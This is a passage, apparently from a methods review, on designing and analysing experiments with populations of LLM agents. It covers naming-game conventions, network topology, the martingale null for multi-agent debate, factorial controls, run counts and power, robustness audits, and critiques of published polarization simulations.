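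To test for it, a researcher can swap the two labels throughout an agent's history. A neutral agent's probabilities should swap too. With two labels and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have at most 1,365 histories, few enough to check them all.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can amplify an individual preference, introduce a new one or override the model's original one. The effect of group size was nonlinear and differed by model. Larger populations don't always make a small bias more decisive. In Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Llama 3.1 70B populations that could mix freely never agreed on either "young" or "old" at any size from 1,000 to 100,000, although the earlier research had found agreement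 on the same pair in smaller groups.

Passaro and colleagues reached these sizes by reusing response probabilities that Flint and colleagues had extracted from the models for each possible memory, instead of calling a model at every step. They also found that the favored label can depend on who meets whom. When any two GPT-4o agents could meet, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in all runs with larger populations. When each agent had only four fixed partners, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with 100,000.

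Neutral copying predicts that each word wins about half the time, which doesn't match the results in either network. The reversal also became clearer as the populations grew, whereas a reversal due to chance would have faded. A bias measured in a freely mixing population is therefore not a safe baseline for the same agents on a sparse network.

### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that agreement in the rewarded naming game might not be spontaneous. The simulation's code trims an agent's list of words after a match, which makes another match on that word more likely. They also argued that the models' training data may have included descriptions of such games, and that the models may be reproducing the known result. When they showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, most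 identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. The models were less able to predict that the whole population would converge.

Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that repeating a successful choice helps a pair but can obstruct a population, because different pairs succeed with different labels. They also asked the models whether they were facing one player or a whole population. The models always answered as if they faced one player, so they couldn't have been carrying out a plan to bring a population together. Agents also abandoned successful labels. Small groups of planted agents that always chose another label could overturn an established one, and some Llama populations switched without them.

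The reply is convincing about which label wins, because knowing the rules of coordination games gives no reason to prefer one arbitrary label and can't easily explain why a population drops a label that works. The reply is less convincing about why the agents agree at all, since models may repeat successful choices because they have learned to play this way. Such agreement would still be an interaction effect, but it would be weak evidence that humans would form conventions by the same route.

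Tanaka's version of the game removes the reward, which weakens the objection but may not eliminate it. The prompt still describes both players as repeatedly choosing a label for the same thing, so agents could infer that they should match. A further control could show agents the same ten labels but attribute them to a random generator. If agents copied these just as readily, their copying wouldn't depend on recognizing a game with a partner.

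### Local camps without repulsion

So far, copying has produced agreement, but on a sparse network it can also leave a population split for a long time. In a ring of twelve agents where six in a row use label A and the other six use B, only the four agents at the two borders have a neighbor with the other label. If a randomly chosen agent copies a random neighbor, the chance that its label changes is one in six, compared with more than half when any agent can copy any other.

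If A and B stand for opposite opinions, this population looks polarized, even though each agent has only copied its neighbors and none has moved away from an opponent or distrusted one. Under neutral copying, the borders move at random until they meet and one camp disappears. The split is therefore temporary, but an experiment may well end before that happens. Passaro and colleagues cite a comparable experiment with people, who reached a global convention when they mixed freely but not when they had fixed neighbors on a line or a sparse random network.

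Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, found lasting local conventions among Gemini 2.0 Flash agents. They ran 432 simulations on eight 16-agent networks, in which each agent had three neighbors and chose from ten letters. First choices in 2,000 separate prompts were spread almost evenly across the letters, so no letter was an obvious initial favorite.

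In the four more clustered networks, where an agent's neighbors tend to be neighbors of each other, pairs matched in 89% to 94% of late interactions, depending on memory length. But these populations kept more letters in use than the less clustered ones. With a memory of ten interactions, they also settled sooner, after about 190 interactions instead of 615, because each neighborhood quickly fixed on its own letter. Agents that linked neighborhoods matched their partners less often than the rest. A researcher who looked only at the matching rate would think these populations had nearly reached consensus.

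These agents earned points for matching, so they weren't copying neutrally. A rule that picks whatever recent partners chose most often best predicted their choices. This difference affects how long camps last. If two of an agent's neighbors use P and one uses J, neutral copying will sometimes move the agent to J, whereas a strict majority rule keeps it at P indefinitely. The experiment therefore shows a split without repulsion, but the camps may have been stable because agents followed the majority.

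Sparse connections alone don't guarantee lasting camps. In Passaro and colleagues' random networks, which have little clustering, 42 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair reached a single label in every run. Sparse networks mostly slowed agreement. With four partners per agent, populations based on the QwQ-32B model took up to 12.2 times as long to agree as when every agent could meet every other, but with 16 partners they took at most 1.8 times as long.

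They then ran a control to separate the effect of fixed neighbors from that of having few connections. It reshuffled all the connections before every interaction but kept each agent's number of connections the same. Agreement came 14% sooner at the median, and 45% sooner in the ten slowest cases. Fixed neighbors had sustained local agreements that delayed agreement across the wider population.

Fixed neighbors had the opposite effect for one pair of words. The Llama populations choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed when they mixed freely, always agreed when each agent had four fixed partners, and failed to agree again when the connections were reshuffled. Sparse networks therefore don't always preserve a split, so a researcher needs to rerun the particular population with reshuffled partners. If the camps then disappear, they depended on lasting neighborhoods, and repulsion between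 opponents isn't needed to explain them.

### When debate leaves average belief unchanged

Neutral copying has a counterpart in debates over questions with right answers. The null model in *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) is a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. Individual debates may move toward the right answer or away from it, but on average an agent's belief in that answer stays constant.

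Each agent in the model keeps a count for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. In each round, agents draw answers from their beliefs and then add the answers they see to their counts. Suppose an agent's counts sum to $n$, its belief in the right answer is $p$, and it sees $M$ answers, each with probability $p$ of being right. Its expected belief afterwards is

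$$\frac{np+Mp}{n+M}=p.$$

For example, an agent with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one has a belief of 0.6. If it sees five answers and all are right, its belief rises to 0.8. If only one is right, its belief falls to 0.4. The average over all possible outcomes is still 0.6.

In a fully connected group, every agent sees the same five answers, so all their beliefs move together. Debate can therefore make agents agree more without making them more accurate. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) also makes this point. The shared movement makes a majority vote less effective, because voting works best when agents make different mistakes. Across seven benchmarks, five Qwen2.5-7B agents averaged 76.9% when they voted without debating and 73.8% when they debated for two rounds before voting. A single agent averaged 72.1%.

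The result requires that an agent's belief equal the average belief of the agents it hears, itself included. Identical agents that all hear one another meet this condition, but so do agents that see only their own earlier answers. Steady accuracy is therefore consistent with both debate and complete isolation. The martingale null can test whether beliefs drift in a consistent direction, but not whether the agents influenced one another.

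Choi and colleagues call the accuracy curves in their experiments "essentially flat", which fits some of their figures much better than others. These are the average accuracies of five fully connected Qwen2.5-7B agents.

| Debate round | Formal logic | School mathematics | Professional medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.4% | 77.4% | 80.2% |
| 2 | 44.9% | 72.7% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 42.5% | 72.4% | 80.3% |
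| 4 | 41.6% | 72.9% | 80.2% |
| 5 | 40.5% | 72.9% | 80.2% |

Accuracy in medicine is flat, but accuracy in formal logic fell in every round, by 8.9 percentage points in total. The formal logic benchmark has 126 questions, and each should count as one observation because the five agents' answers to it aren't independent. The fall is then more than two standard errors from zero unless the changes varied enormously between questions, as they would if about a quarter of the questions had flipped completely, from all five agents being right to all five being wrong or the reverse. This is also the largest of the model's changes on seven benchmarks, and the largest of seven tends to look impressive by chance. Even so, the steady fall is poor support for a martingale.

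The table may also omit the largest change, because it starts at round 1, and in the paper's notation round 0 is the answer before debate. A single Qwen agent got 81% of arithmetic questions right, but the debating agents averaged 54% in round 1. Some of that gap could come from failures to extract the final answer from the text, which the paper shows can alter scores considerably. Including round 0, scored in the same way, would show how much accuracy fell after the first exchange.

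Choi and colleagues also checked this more directly by repeating the next round of a debate five times from the same starting point. Across two models and three rounds of formal logic, average accuracy changed by no more than 2.3 points, and five of the six changes were slight rises. This supports the martingale over single steps. But this check connected the agents in a ring, where the theory doesn't guarantee the result, so it doesn't explain away the decline in the fully connected group.

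A consistent drift requires something that treats right and wrong answers differently. When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to fix each agent's answer once it was right, the group's accuracy on formal logic after five rounds and a vote rose from 50% to 68%. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that giving more weight to confident answers has a similar effect in theory, if confident answers are more likely to be right. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), the drift comes from each agent's private critique of the debate. A critique that favored wrong answers would lower accuracy, which could explain the decline in accuracy on formal logic. Having agents reconsider their answers alone would test whether the decline depends on debate.

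Opinion questions have no right answer, but the same null can apply to the probability of choosing one side. The null doesn't automatically extend to free text or continuous scores. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) explains that the proof needs a fixed set of answers and agents that update by adding counts.

*Martingale Score* (2025) offers a test that doesn't depend on those counts. It regresses each change in belief on the belief beforehand, and under a martingale the slope is zero. A positive slope means beliefs tend to become more entrenched. Regression to the mean can distort this test. In the earlier example with an intraclass correlation of 0.2, agents that never changed their minds would give a slope of −0.8 if the researcher used the same answer as the starting belief and as the baseline for measuring change. Using separate answers for the two avoids the problem.

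## Combining the controls in one experiment

No single control shows how much each cause contributes to the final result. To find out, a researcher can run several controls as conditions of one experiment, adding one possible cause at a time. The dispersions in this table are invented.

| Condition | Final dispersion | Change from previous condition | What the change estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
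| No persona, no contact, asked once | 0.10 | | |
| Persona, asked once | 0.50 | +0.40 | Disagreement that the personas introduce |
| Persona, asked every round, still alone | 0.42 | −0.08 | Repeated questioning and drift toward the model's default |
| Persona, messages from random partners | 0.30 | −0.12 | Reading other agents' messages |
| Full simulation, agents choose partners | 0.45 | +0.15 | Partner selection |

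Interaction raised dispersion by only 0.03 relative to isolated agents on the same schedule, because two larger effects nearly cancelled. Messages from random partners lowered dispersion by 0.12, and letting agents choose their partners raised it by 0.15. Comparing the full population with the persona-only one (0.45 and 0.50) would instead suggest that discussion slightly reduced disagreement.

The accuracy of these estimates depends on how well the conditions are matched. Isolated agents should write as much as agents in the other conditions, random and chosen partners should supply the same number of messages, and every condition should use the same model. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) includes no-persona and party-only controls on Gemini 2.0 and a multi-agent condition on GPT-5.1, so subtracting either control from the multi-agent result would mix the effect of discussion with the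 difference between models.

### Why the order matters

The sequence adds personas before contact, but adding contact first can give different estimates. Suppose all agents answer every round, and the researcher also runs agents that have no personas and read messages from random partners. The dispersions in this example are also invented.

| | Alone | Random partners |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.10 | 0.07 |
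| Persona | 0.42 | 0.30 |

Contact lowers dispersion by 0.12 among agents with personas but by only 0.03 among those without, which disagreed little to begin with. Personas raise dispersion by 0.32 without contact and by 0.23 with it. Changing the two factors one after the other, in either order, gives only one of the two estimates for each factor.

A factorial design runs all four combinations and reports how much the effect of contact depends on personas:

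$$(0.30-0.42)-(0.07-0.10)=-0.09.$$

Statisticians call this quantity an interaction, but "non-additivity" is less confusing in a study of agents that interact. Its size depends on the scale used to measure dispersion. Contact removed about 30% of the dispersion in both rows, so there would be almost no non-additivity on a logarithmic scale. The researcher should choose the scale before seeing the results.

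The personality study by Zheng and colleagues used a factorial design in which agents had a private briefing, a conversation, both or neither. The table shows the effects on drift.

| Budget scenario | Effect of conversation, without / with briefing | Effect of briefing, without / with conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Community grants | +1.23 / +0.92 | −0.43 / −0.73 |
| Workforce transition | +0.38 / +0.91 | −0.27 / +0.26 |

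In the workforce scenario, the briefing reduced drift among isolated agents and increased it among agents that talked. This reversal could be chance, because some conditions had only three or five runs and, judging by the reported intervals, the non-additivity in each scenario is about one and a half standard errors from zero.

Bin Tareaf found a stronger case by crossing three levels of openness with three levels of agreeableness. Raising openness increased opinion variance from 0.53 to 1.38 in the least agreeable Llama-3.1-8B populations but reduced it from 0.97 to 0.44 in the most agreeable ones. An experiment that varied only openness could have found either effect, depending on how agreeable its agents were.

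Agents can't choose partners without contact, so a full factorial version of the invented experiment crosses two persona settings with three kinds of contact (none, random partners and chosen partners), for six conditions. The isolated agents' first answers serve as the one-time answers, so those need no separate runs.

### Counting runs, not agents

Each run has one final dispersion, so the sample size for that measure is the number of runs. Counting agents instead is an easier mistake to make when each agent has its own score, such as the distance it moved. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls this mistake pseudoreplication and recommends finding the level at which the experiment starts afresh, which in simulations is typically the random seed.

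If agents in the same run have a correlation of $\rho$, then $k$ agents per run inflate the variance of the overall average by a factor of

$$1+(k-1)\rho.$$

With ten agents per run and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so 100 agents from ten runs provide about as much information as 18 independent agents. Zheng and colleagues estimated correlations from −0.08 to 0.13 for groups of eight. At the highest value, 40 agents provided about as much information as 21 independent agents.

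That highest value came from agents that never talked, which is odd if conversation makes agents dependent. The estimates are probably too rough to compare, because each condition had only five to eight runs. The case for counting runs therefore rests on the design, in which agents read one another's messages. A low correlation estimated from a few runs does not justify counting agents instead.

Sometimes even the run is too small a unit of analysis. Bin Tareaf's grid had 72 runs but only nine personality mixes, so a claim about personality mixes in general is based on nine observations. With the mix as the unit, the non-additivity had a p-value of 0.03 in the main model, but the p-value stayed below 0.05 in only three of the nine analyses that each left out one mix. The result was much more robust in Qwen2.5-14B, where all nine were significant.

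### How many runs

A permutation test can't give a small p-value when an experiment has very few runs, however large the effect. With three runs in each of two conditions, there are 20 ways to assign the six runs to the conditions. The most extreme assignment and the same assignment with the conditions swapped both count, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1.

| Runs per condition | Smallest p-value, independent runs | Smallest p-value, paired runs |
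|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.0002 | 0.008 |

The last column applies when each run has a partner with the same seed in the other condition and the test randomly swaps the two. Pairing can remove noise from sources such as the draw of personas, but it leaves fewer possible arrangements. When Zheng and colleagues removed their memory system and ran three populations per condition, drift rose by 1.71 points in one scenario and 0.96 in the other. Both results had a p-value of 0.10, the lowest the test could produce with that many populations.

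The electric-vehicle experiment compared five discussion runs with three isolated runs, so the smallest p-value a permutation test can give is 1/56, or about 0.018. Multiplying by six to correct for testing six models raises that to 0.11. A t-test has no such minimum, but it assumes that run outcomes roughly follow a bell curve, and three runs are too few to check that.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ at the 5% level, each condition needs about

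$$n\approx\frac{16\,s^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs, where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs. If $s$ is 0.08 and the smallest difference worth detecting is 0.05, that is about 41 runs per condition. Detecting half the difference takes four times as many. Non-additivity compares four noisy averages instead of two, so detecting 0.05 of it takes about 82 runs in each of the four conditions.

A small pilot won't estimate $s$ precisely enough for this formula. If five pilot runs give $s = 0.08$, the required number of runs could plausibly be from 15 to about 340.

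Even studies with many runs by current standards can detect only large effects. For example, Tomašević and colleagues calculated that comparing 30 simulated months with 30 real ones gave them 80% power to detect a difference of 0.91 standard deviations at the 1% significance level. Adding agents to each run helps only if it reduces the variation between runs.

### Arguing that contact had no effect

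A small experiment can produce a large p-value even when an effect exists, so a large p-value isn't evidence of no effect. To argue that contact made no difference, a researcher first sets an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. If the 90% confidence interval for the interaction effect lies entirely within the margin, the data support practical equivalence. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin.

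The invented interaction effect is +0.03, with 41 runs per condition, a standard deviation of 0.08 and a margin of 0.05. The researcher can't claim equivalence because the 90% interval, about 0.00 to 0.06, extends past the margin, and can't claim an effect because the 95% interval includes zero. An estimate of +0.01 would have supported equivalence, because its 90% interval of −0.02 to +0.04 falls within the margin.

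By this standard, the result for Claude Opus 5 in the electric-vehicle experiment is inconclusive. The estimated interaction effect was +0.02, but the 90% interval could be as narrow as −0.01 to +0.05 or as wide as −0.06 to +0.10, depending on how much the runs varied.

Equivalence is too easy to show with a measure that hardly responds to anything. Bin Tareaf tested whether polarization was related to groups' success at choosing between two candidates when no agent had all the relevant facts. For all four polarization measures, the tests ruled out a correlation of 0.20 or more in either direction. But groups chose correctly only about 12% of the time in nearly every condition, so any relationship would have been hard to detect. Bin Tareaf treats the result as a limitation of the task.

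### Choosing the measure in advance

In Bin Tareaf's populations, making all agents more agreeable reduced opinion variance by about 0.47 but increased mean absolute opinion by about 0.21. The share of replies between opposing sides fell by 11 percentage points. A researcher who chose a measure after seeing these results could report either that agreeableness reduced polarization or that it increased polarization.

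Testing many measures also produces false positives. With six independent measures and no real effects, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 26%. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) argues that this problem is at least as serious with simulated data as in human research, because the researcher also chooses the temperature, how much information the model receives and whether to rescale its answers.

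The main measure should depend on the claim. Dispersion fits a claim of convergence, mean absolute opinion fits drift to extremes, and a split calls for a measure of separation and group balance. Before the main runs, the researcher should record the measure, the round at which it will be taken, the rule for unusable answers and the equivalence margin. Pilot runs can inform these decisions but shouldn't count as evidence. Zheng and colleagues named their questionnaire as the main outcome in the paper but didn't publicly register that choice beforehand, so readers can't check when they made it.

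### When the average hides opposite outcomes

Suppose 20 isolated populations all end with dispersions near 0.42. Of 20 populations with contact, ten end near 0.05 and ten near 0.79. Both sets average 0.42, so interaction has no effect on average dispersion, even though contact produced near-consensus in half the runs and a wide division in the other half.

Comparing whole distributions reveals this. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two sets in the share of runs at or below any value. Here it is 0.5, because half the populations with contact lie below all the isolated ones. Randomly reassigning the 40 runs to the two conditions produces a gap that large only about 1% of the time. The Wasserstein distance, calculated by sorting each set, matching the runs in order and averaging the absolute differences, is 0.37 on the original opinion scale. Chance inflates both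 measures, so the researcher needs to compare them with their values in the reshuffled runs.

In Zheng and colleagues' data, conversation increased average drift among briefed agents by almost the same amount in both scenarios, but it may have affected the variance between runs differently. The variance with conversation was about half that of isolated runs in the grant scenario and four times as high in the workforce scenario. With eight and five runs, those ratios could be due to chance. A plot with one point per run would at least let readers see the spread.

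### Small choices with large effects

All these comparisons keep the prompts and software fixed. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026) and *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (October 2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues tested what happens when those change. They used four models and 30 runs per condition.

In one experiment, two agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both agents earned three points if they both cooperated and one if they both defected. If only one defected, it earned five and its partner earned nothing. The persona described a strategic player and was written as prose, a bulleted list or a table. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98% of the time with the prose version and 23% with the bulleted one. Switching from prose to bullets reduced cooperation by 78 percentage points for Claude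 Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The wording differed slightly, in that the prose version has "staying competitive" at the end of a sentence, while the bulleted version has a separate instruction to stay strategic and competitive. But the table has the same separate instruction, and GPT-5.2 agents given the table still cooperated about 97% of the time, so the extra emphasis alone can't explain the drop.

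The effect of format also depended on the opponent. The table shows the change in GPT-5.2's cooperation rate, in percentage points. The middle column averages the size of the change over four scripted opponents, such as one that always defects.

| Change in persona format | Scripted opponents | Another GPT-5.2 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prose to bullets | 27 | 75 |
| Prose to table | 59 | 1 |

Testing prompts against scripted opponents would have suggested that the table format was the bigger problem, but it made almost no difference when two LLM agents interacted. Checking prompts on single agents therefore can't replace checking them on interacting populations.

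In the other experiment, agents with fixed stances discussed AI regulation. Assortativity, their tendency to interact with agents of the same stance, is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when agents have no contact across stances. Changing GPT-5.2 personas from bullets to prose lowered assortativity by 0.19. The corresponding change was 0.04 for Gemini and statistically undetectable for the other two models. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action, such as replying or reposting, under both formats in 99.7% of matched decisions, so the format mainly affected whom they responded to.

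The two papers report different effects for other settings with GPT-5.2. In the May paper, showing agents ten posts instead of five increased assortativity by 0.03, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the October paper, the number of posts made no difference and activity increased assortativity by 0.07. The May paper didn't correct for multiple comparisons, which might explain the discrepancy over posts but not the one over activity. Thirty runs per condition evidently weren't enough to establish how sensitive even one model is to these settings.

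Ye and colleagues propose a Social Simulation Audit Card for reporting such checks:

1. State the claim and what must stay the same for it to hold, such as the direction of an effect.
2. List the choices to vary, and label each as relevant to the social process or as a detail of implementation.
3. Record the alternatives, the number of runs and the criterion for preserving the claim before examining results.
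4. Report how much each change affected the outcome, with its uncertainty.
5. Classify the claim as robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive.

A claim is scope-limited if it holds only in networks where like-minded agents start out connected, and implementation-sensitive if it disappears when a persona is reformatted as a bulleted list. The study's own claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably was implementation-sensitive. Its result on echo chambers was inconclusive because it had no threshold for deciding whether one was present.

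The labels in step 2 are debatable. Ye and colleagues treat how often agents are active as an implementation detail, but how often people use a platform is surely part of the social process. Relabeling a factor as relevant after it produces a damaging result would turn a failed claim into a limited one, which is a good reason to fix the labels before the runs.

### Variation between seeds and between setups

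Repeating a simulation with new seeds shows how much its outcome varies under one setup, but not how much it would vary with another prompt, model or protocol. Resampling, isolation and shuffling all have this limitation because they reuse the experiment's setup.

Suppose the true interaction effect varies across equally reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of $\tau$. If a researcher tests $m$ wordings with $n$ runs per condition for each, the variance of the average estimated effect is

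$$\frac{\tau^2}{m}+\frac{2s^2}{mn}.$$

Adding runs per wording shrinks only the second term. With $\tau=0.10$ and $s=0.08$, one wording with 40 runs per condition gives a standard error of 0.10 for the effect across wordings. Eight wordings with five runs each per condition use the same total number of runs and give a standard error of 0.04.

Differences between models can be at least that large. In the electric-vehicle experiment, the six models' interaction effects had a standard deviation of 0.13, at least three times the likely standard error of each effect. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues recommend reporting which model was used and ideally varying it, much as researchers report human participants' demographics. The six models aren't a random sample from any larger population, so their average is hard to interpret and it is better to report each model separately.

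Larger populations don't solve the problem either. *Bias Cascade* (2026) tested whether simulations reproduce known social effects. Success depended on the model and on the wording of the shared role instruction, but not significantly on population size or background information.

Bin Tareaf found that making agents more neurotic increased opinion variance in all nine settings tested, which included different networks, a higher temperature and another model. The increase ranged from 0.08 to 0.29. The combined effect of openness and agreeableness was less consistent. It appeared in three of the four models that followed their personas well enough to test, but not in Qwen2.5-7B.

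The results also depended on the choice of topics. With two topics, only raising a trait had significant effects, which Bin Tareaf initially reported as a finding. With six topics, lowering traits also had significant effects in 14 of 20 comparisons, so Bin Tareaf withdrew the claim.

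## What controlled studies have found about splits, convergence and extremes

Several prominent simulations have no isolated population, so the strength of their claims depends on the comparisons they did make.

### A thousand agents in two camps

In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 1,000 GPT-3.5 agents discuss partisanship, gun control or an abortion ban. Each agent had only a stance on a five-point scale from left to right, with no occupation or background. At the start, 40% were neutral, 20% were moderate on each side and 10% were at each extreme. Each agent had about four contacts, regardless of opinion.

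In each round, an agent wrote a message supporting its stance, read another agent's stance and message, and decided whether it would enjoy talking further. If it declined, the software assigned it a random new partner. The agent then tried to persuade its partner, and later chose its stance again after reading its contacts' messages. Agents could therefore keep allies and drop opponents, although the prompt didn't tell them to.

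The neutral group shrank on every issue, to 22.5% for partisanship, 5.1% for abortion and 0.4% for gun control. The other agents formed a larger camp on the left and a smaller one on the right.

Two camps also formed on abortion when 80% of agents started neutral and none started at the extremes, so the starting opinions can't explain the size of the camps. The shape of the starting network also made little difference. But when agents kept their original contacts or met random ones, one side ended up with about 75% of the population. Letting agents choose their partners therefore seems to have kept both camps large.

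Agents exchanged messages in all these versions, so none of them shows whether contact made agents leave the neutral position. At least two other things could have done so. One is the task of writing in support of a stance. One neutral agent given this task wrote that it strongly supported the Democratic Party, though the basic prompt for the task contains no messages from other agents. The other is the wording of the main question. On partisanship, the neutral answer was "do not have a tendency", and the question in every round began "Have you been persuaded to decide your tendency". An agent asked this for 40 rounds might eventually pick a side without any persuasion.

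Piao and colleagues tested whether the model's own leaning was responsible by pairing agents that already agreed and having one send the other a persuasive message. Right-leaning agents sometimes switched sides, but left-leaning agents never did. Llama-3 populations leaned the other way, which is consistent with a default opinion that varies by model.

Piao and colleagues then had agents judge whether each change in their own stance was plausible. If an agent answered no, it tried again, up to a retry limit. On average, more than 60% of updates failed the first check. With the checks in place, the two camps were balanced, and the researchers conclude that polarization comes from interaction rather than from the model's bias.

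The result suggests that a split doesn't require a left lean. But the split may not require interaction either, because the agents still answered the same question every round. The checks could also help preserve the camps if jumps to the other side fail them more often than small changes do.

A test on the flat-Earth theory is similarly ambiguous. All the agents strongly rejected the theory within ten rounds, which Piao and colleagues take as evidence that their system isn't predisposed to polarize. The result shows that the setup doesn't split agents on every topic, but a strong default pull toward rejecting the theory would produce the same result without any discussion.

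The published version, *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), drops "human-like" from the title but keeps the conclusion about interaction. The more cautious title is justified, because human results vary so much that many quite different simulations would resemble some of them. On the preprint's measure, the simulated camp sizes differed from three sets of Twitter data by an average of 0.21, while the human datasets collected for the preprint differed from one another by 0.45.

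Both versions also report an echo-chamber effect, in which agents tended to become more extreme when their like-minded contacts were more extreme than they were. Some of this would happen without influence, because an agent at the end of the scale can't have more extreme contacts or become more extreme, whereas a moderate agent can do both. Shuffling contacts among agents with the same stance would correct for this. The reported backfire effect involved only 0.82% to 2.12% of agents, and Yang found no backfire when setting the opponent's opinion experimentally.

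Some of the significance tests treat rounds, rather than runs, as the data points. For example, Piao and colleagues report, based on the last five rounds in each condition, that adding neutral influencers reduced polarization by 28.5%, with a very small p-value. That p-value therefore doesn't show that new runs would differ in the same way.

The evidence that interaction drives polarization is strongest for partner choice. Two large camps persisted when agents chose their contacts, but one side dominated when contacts were fixed or random. We don't know whether the agents would have moved away from neutral without messages from others. Running the same prompts with an empty message list would answer that.

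### Camps written into the prompt

Instructions can also create or sustain a split. Telling agents to dismiss opposing information preserved the assigned camps in experiments by Chuang and colleagues and by Yang. Group labels left GPT-4.1 agents more divided about electric vehicles. In a 100-agent version of their simulation, Piao and colleagues varied the share of agents prompted to show confirmation bias or to prefer like-minded partners. Polarization rose with the share in both cases, and it also rose when they told half the agents to stereotype others.

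The PIMMUR audit, revised in September 2026, covered 576 studies in 350 papers. It found that 50.6% of the prompts constrained the outcome and that 91.1% of the papers failed at least one of the audit's principles. Models recognized the experiment in 65.2% of cases, which biases the results if they then produce the outcome they think is expected. A no-interaction control removes this effect only if its prompt reveals the experiment as much as the interaction prompt does. A prompt that mentions friends' tweets about gun control may reveal more than one that only asks for an opinion.

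A prompted bias can still be a legitimate treatment. To test whether confirmation bias increases polarization among these agents, an experimenter has to give some agents the bias and compare them with agents that lack it. The reasoning becomes circular only when a researcher presents the resulting split as spontaneous. The experiments that varied the share of biased agents are therefore sound in principle, although they can't explain why agents without the instruction formed camps.

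Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, turn this reply into a method. They predict which way a one-sentence rule about behavior will move the group outcome, then add it to every agent's profile. The baseline uses the same model, profiles, starting conditions and interaction schedule, without the added rule. They tested 23 rules across four simulated worlds, including one on residential segregation and one on group polarization. For 12 of the rules, the 90% interval lay entirely in the predicted direction.

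The results also show that testing only one sentence establishes little. Different wordings of a rule about disliking inequality shifted the outcome in opposite directions, and moving a sentence elsewhere in the profile could change its effect.

A real effect also doesn't have to depend on interaction. In the world designed to study whether cooperation spreads between agents, some rules changed contributions in the first period, before agents had seen what their partners did. Similarly, a sentence about confirmation bias could make an agent repeat its stance even if it never reads an opposing message. Giving the same sentence to isolated agents would show how much of its effect depends on interaction.

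A biased prompt doesn't guarantee a split either. Fadel and colleagues gave about half their agents a confirmation-bias instruction, yet the assigned camps mostly disappeared. In 40 of the 72 runs on sparse networks, at least one agent remained on each side. They shuffled the sides among the agents in those runs, and in only five did neighbors share a side more often than chance predicts. Most of the remaining disagreement therefore didn't form clear local camps. Every run included biased agents, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction slowed the loss of disagreement.

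### Would isolated agents have agreed too?

In this experiment, a share of the loss of variance occurred without contact between agents, and that share depended on the model. Groups still ended with less variance than solo agents in 98 of 108 comparisons. The table compares solo agents with fully connected groups after ten rounds.

| Model | Starting variance | Final variance, solo | Final variance, group | Share of the group's loss that also occurs alone |
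|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.660 | 0.423 | 0.068 | 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.554 | 0.270 | 0.011 | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.506 | 0.281 | 0.147 | 63% |

The extra loss of variance in groups doesn't seem to depend on the model that scored the texts. When Fadel and colleagues used the agents' self-declared stances instead, groups again had less variance than solo agents in 98 of 108 comparisons.

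The comparisons are not fully independent, because each solo population serves as the control for three groups and the same three random seeds set the starting stances for every model and topic. Group agents also read much more text than solo agents did. The interaction effect is large enough that these problems probably don't account for all of it, but its exact size is uncertain.

It is also unclear why the groups converged where they did. In each of 21 runs, all the agents ended at one end of the scale, although the starting stances were balanced around neutral. Averaging would have left them near the middle. Discussion may have amplified a lean that the agents already shared, since the average opinion in solo populations typically ended 0.29 from neutral on a scale from −1 to +1. Or a small chance majority may have grown as agents read one another. A shared lean is more likely if groups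 end on the same side with every seed, and chance probably matters more if the side varies. The reported categories combine both sides, so they can't be used to distinguish these explanations.

In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had agents discuss whether a ship is still the same ship after every part has been replaced, a question with no factual answer. They drew random pairs from 140 agents. One agent argued for its opinion, and the other accepted, rejected or ignored it, moving at most one step on a seven-point scale. Some populations discussed the statement that the ship is the same, and others the statement that it is different.

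When opinions started evenly spread, both Llama and Mistral populations came to agree with whichever statement they received. Because the statements contradict each other, a tendency to agree with the wording can explain both results, but a shared belief about the ship can't. Agents were paired at random and membership was fixed, so the agreement also can't come from partner choice or from the turnover that made some Moltbook forums appear to converge.

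The published version, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella, 2025), argues that the agents converged through one-sided persuasion rather than blind conformity. They accepted a partner's opinion more readily when it was more favorable to the statement. The preprint shows this pattern clearly in Mistral agents, but reports that Llama agents accepted almost any opinion at a high rate. That alone can't explain why Llama populations ended up agreeing with the statement, because moves toward agreement and disagreement should roughly cancel out when opinions are evenly spread. The Llama agents must also have had some preference for agreement, and the effect of even a weak preference could build up over many conversations.

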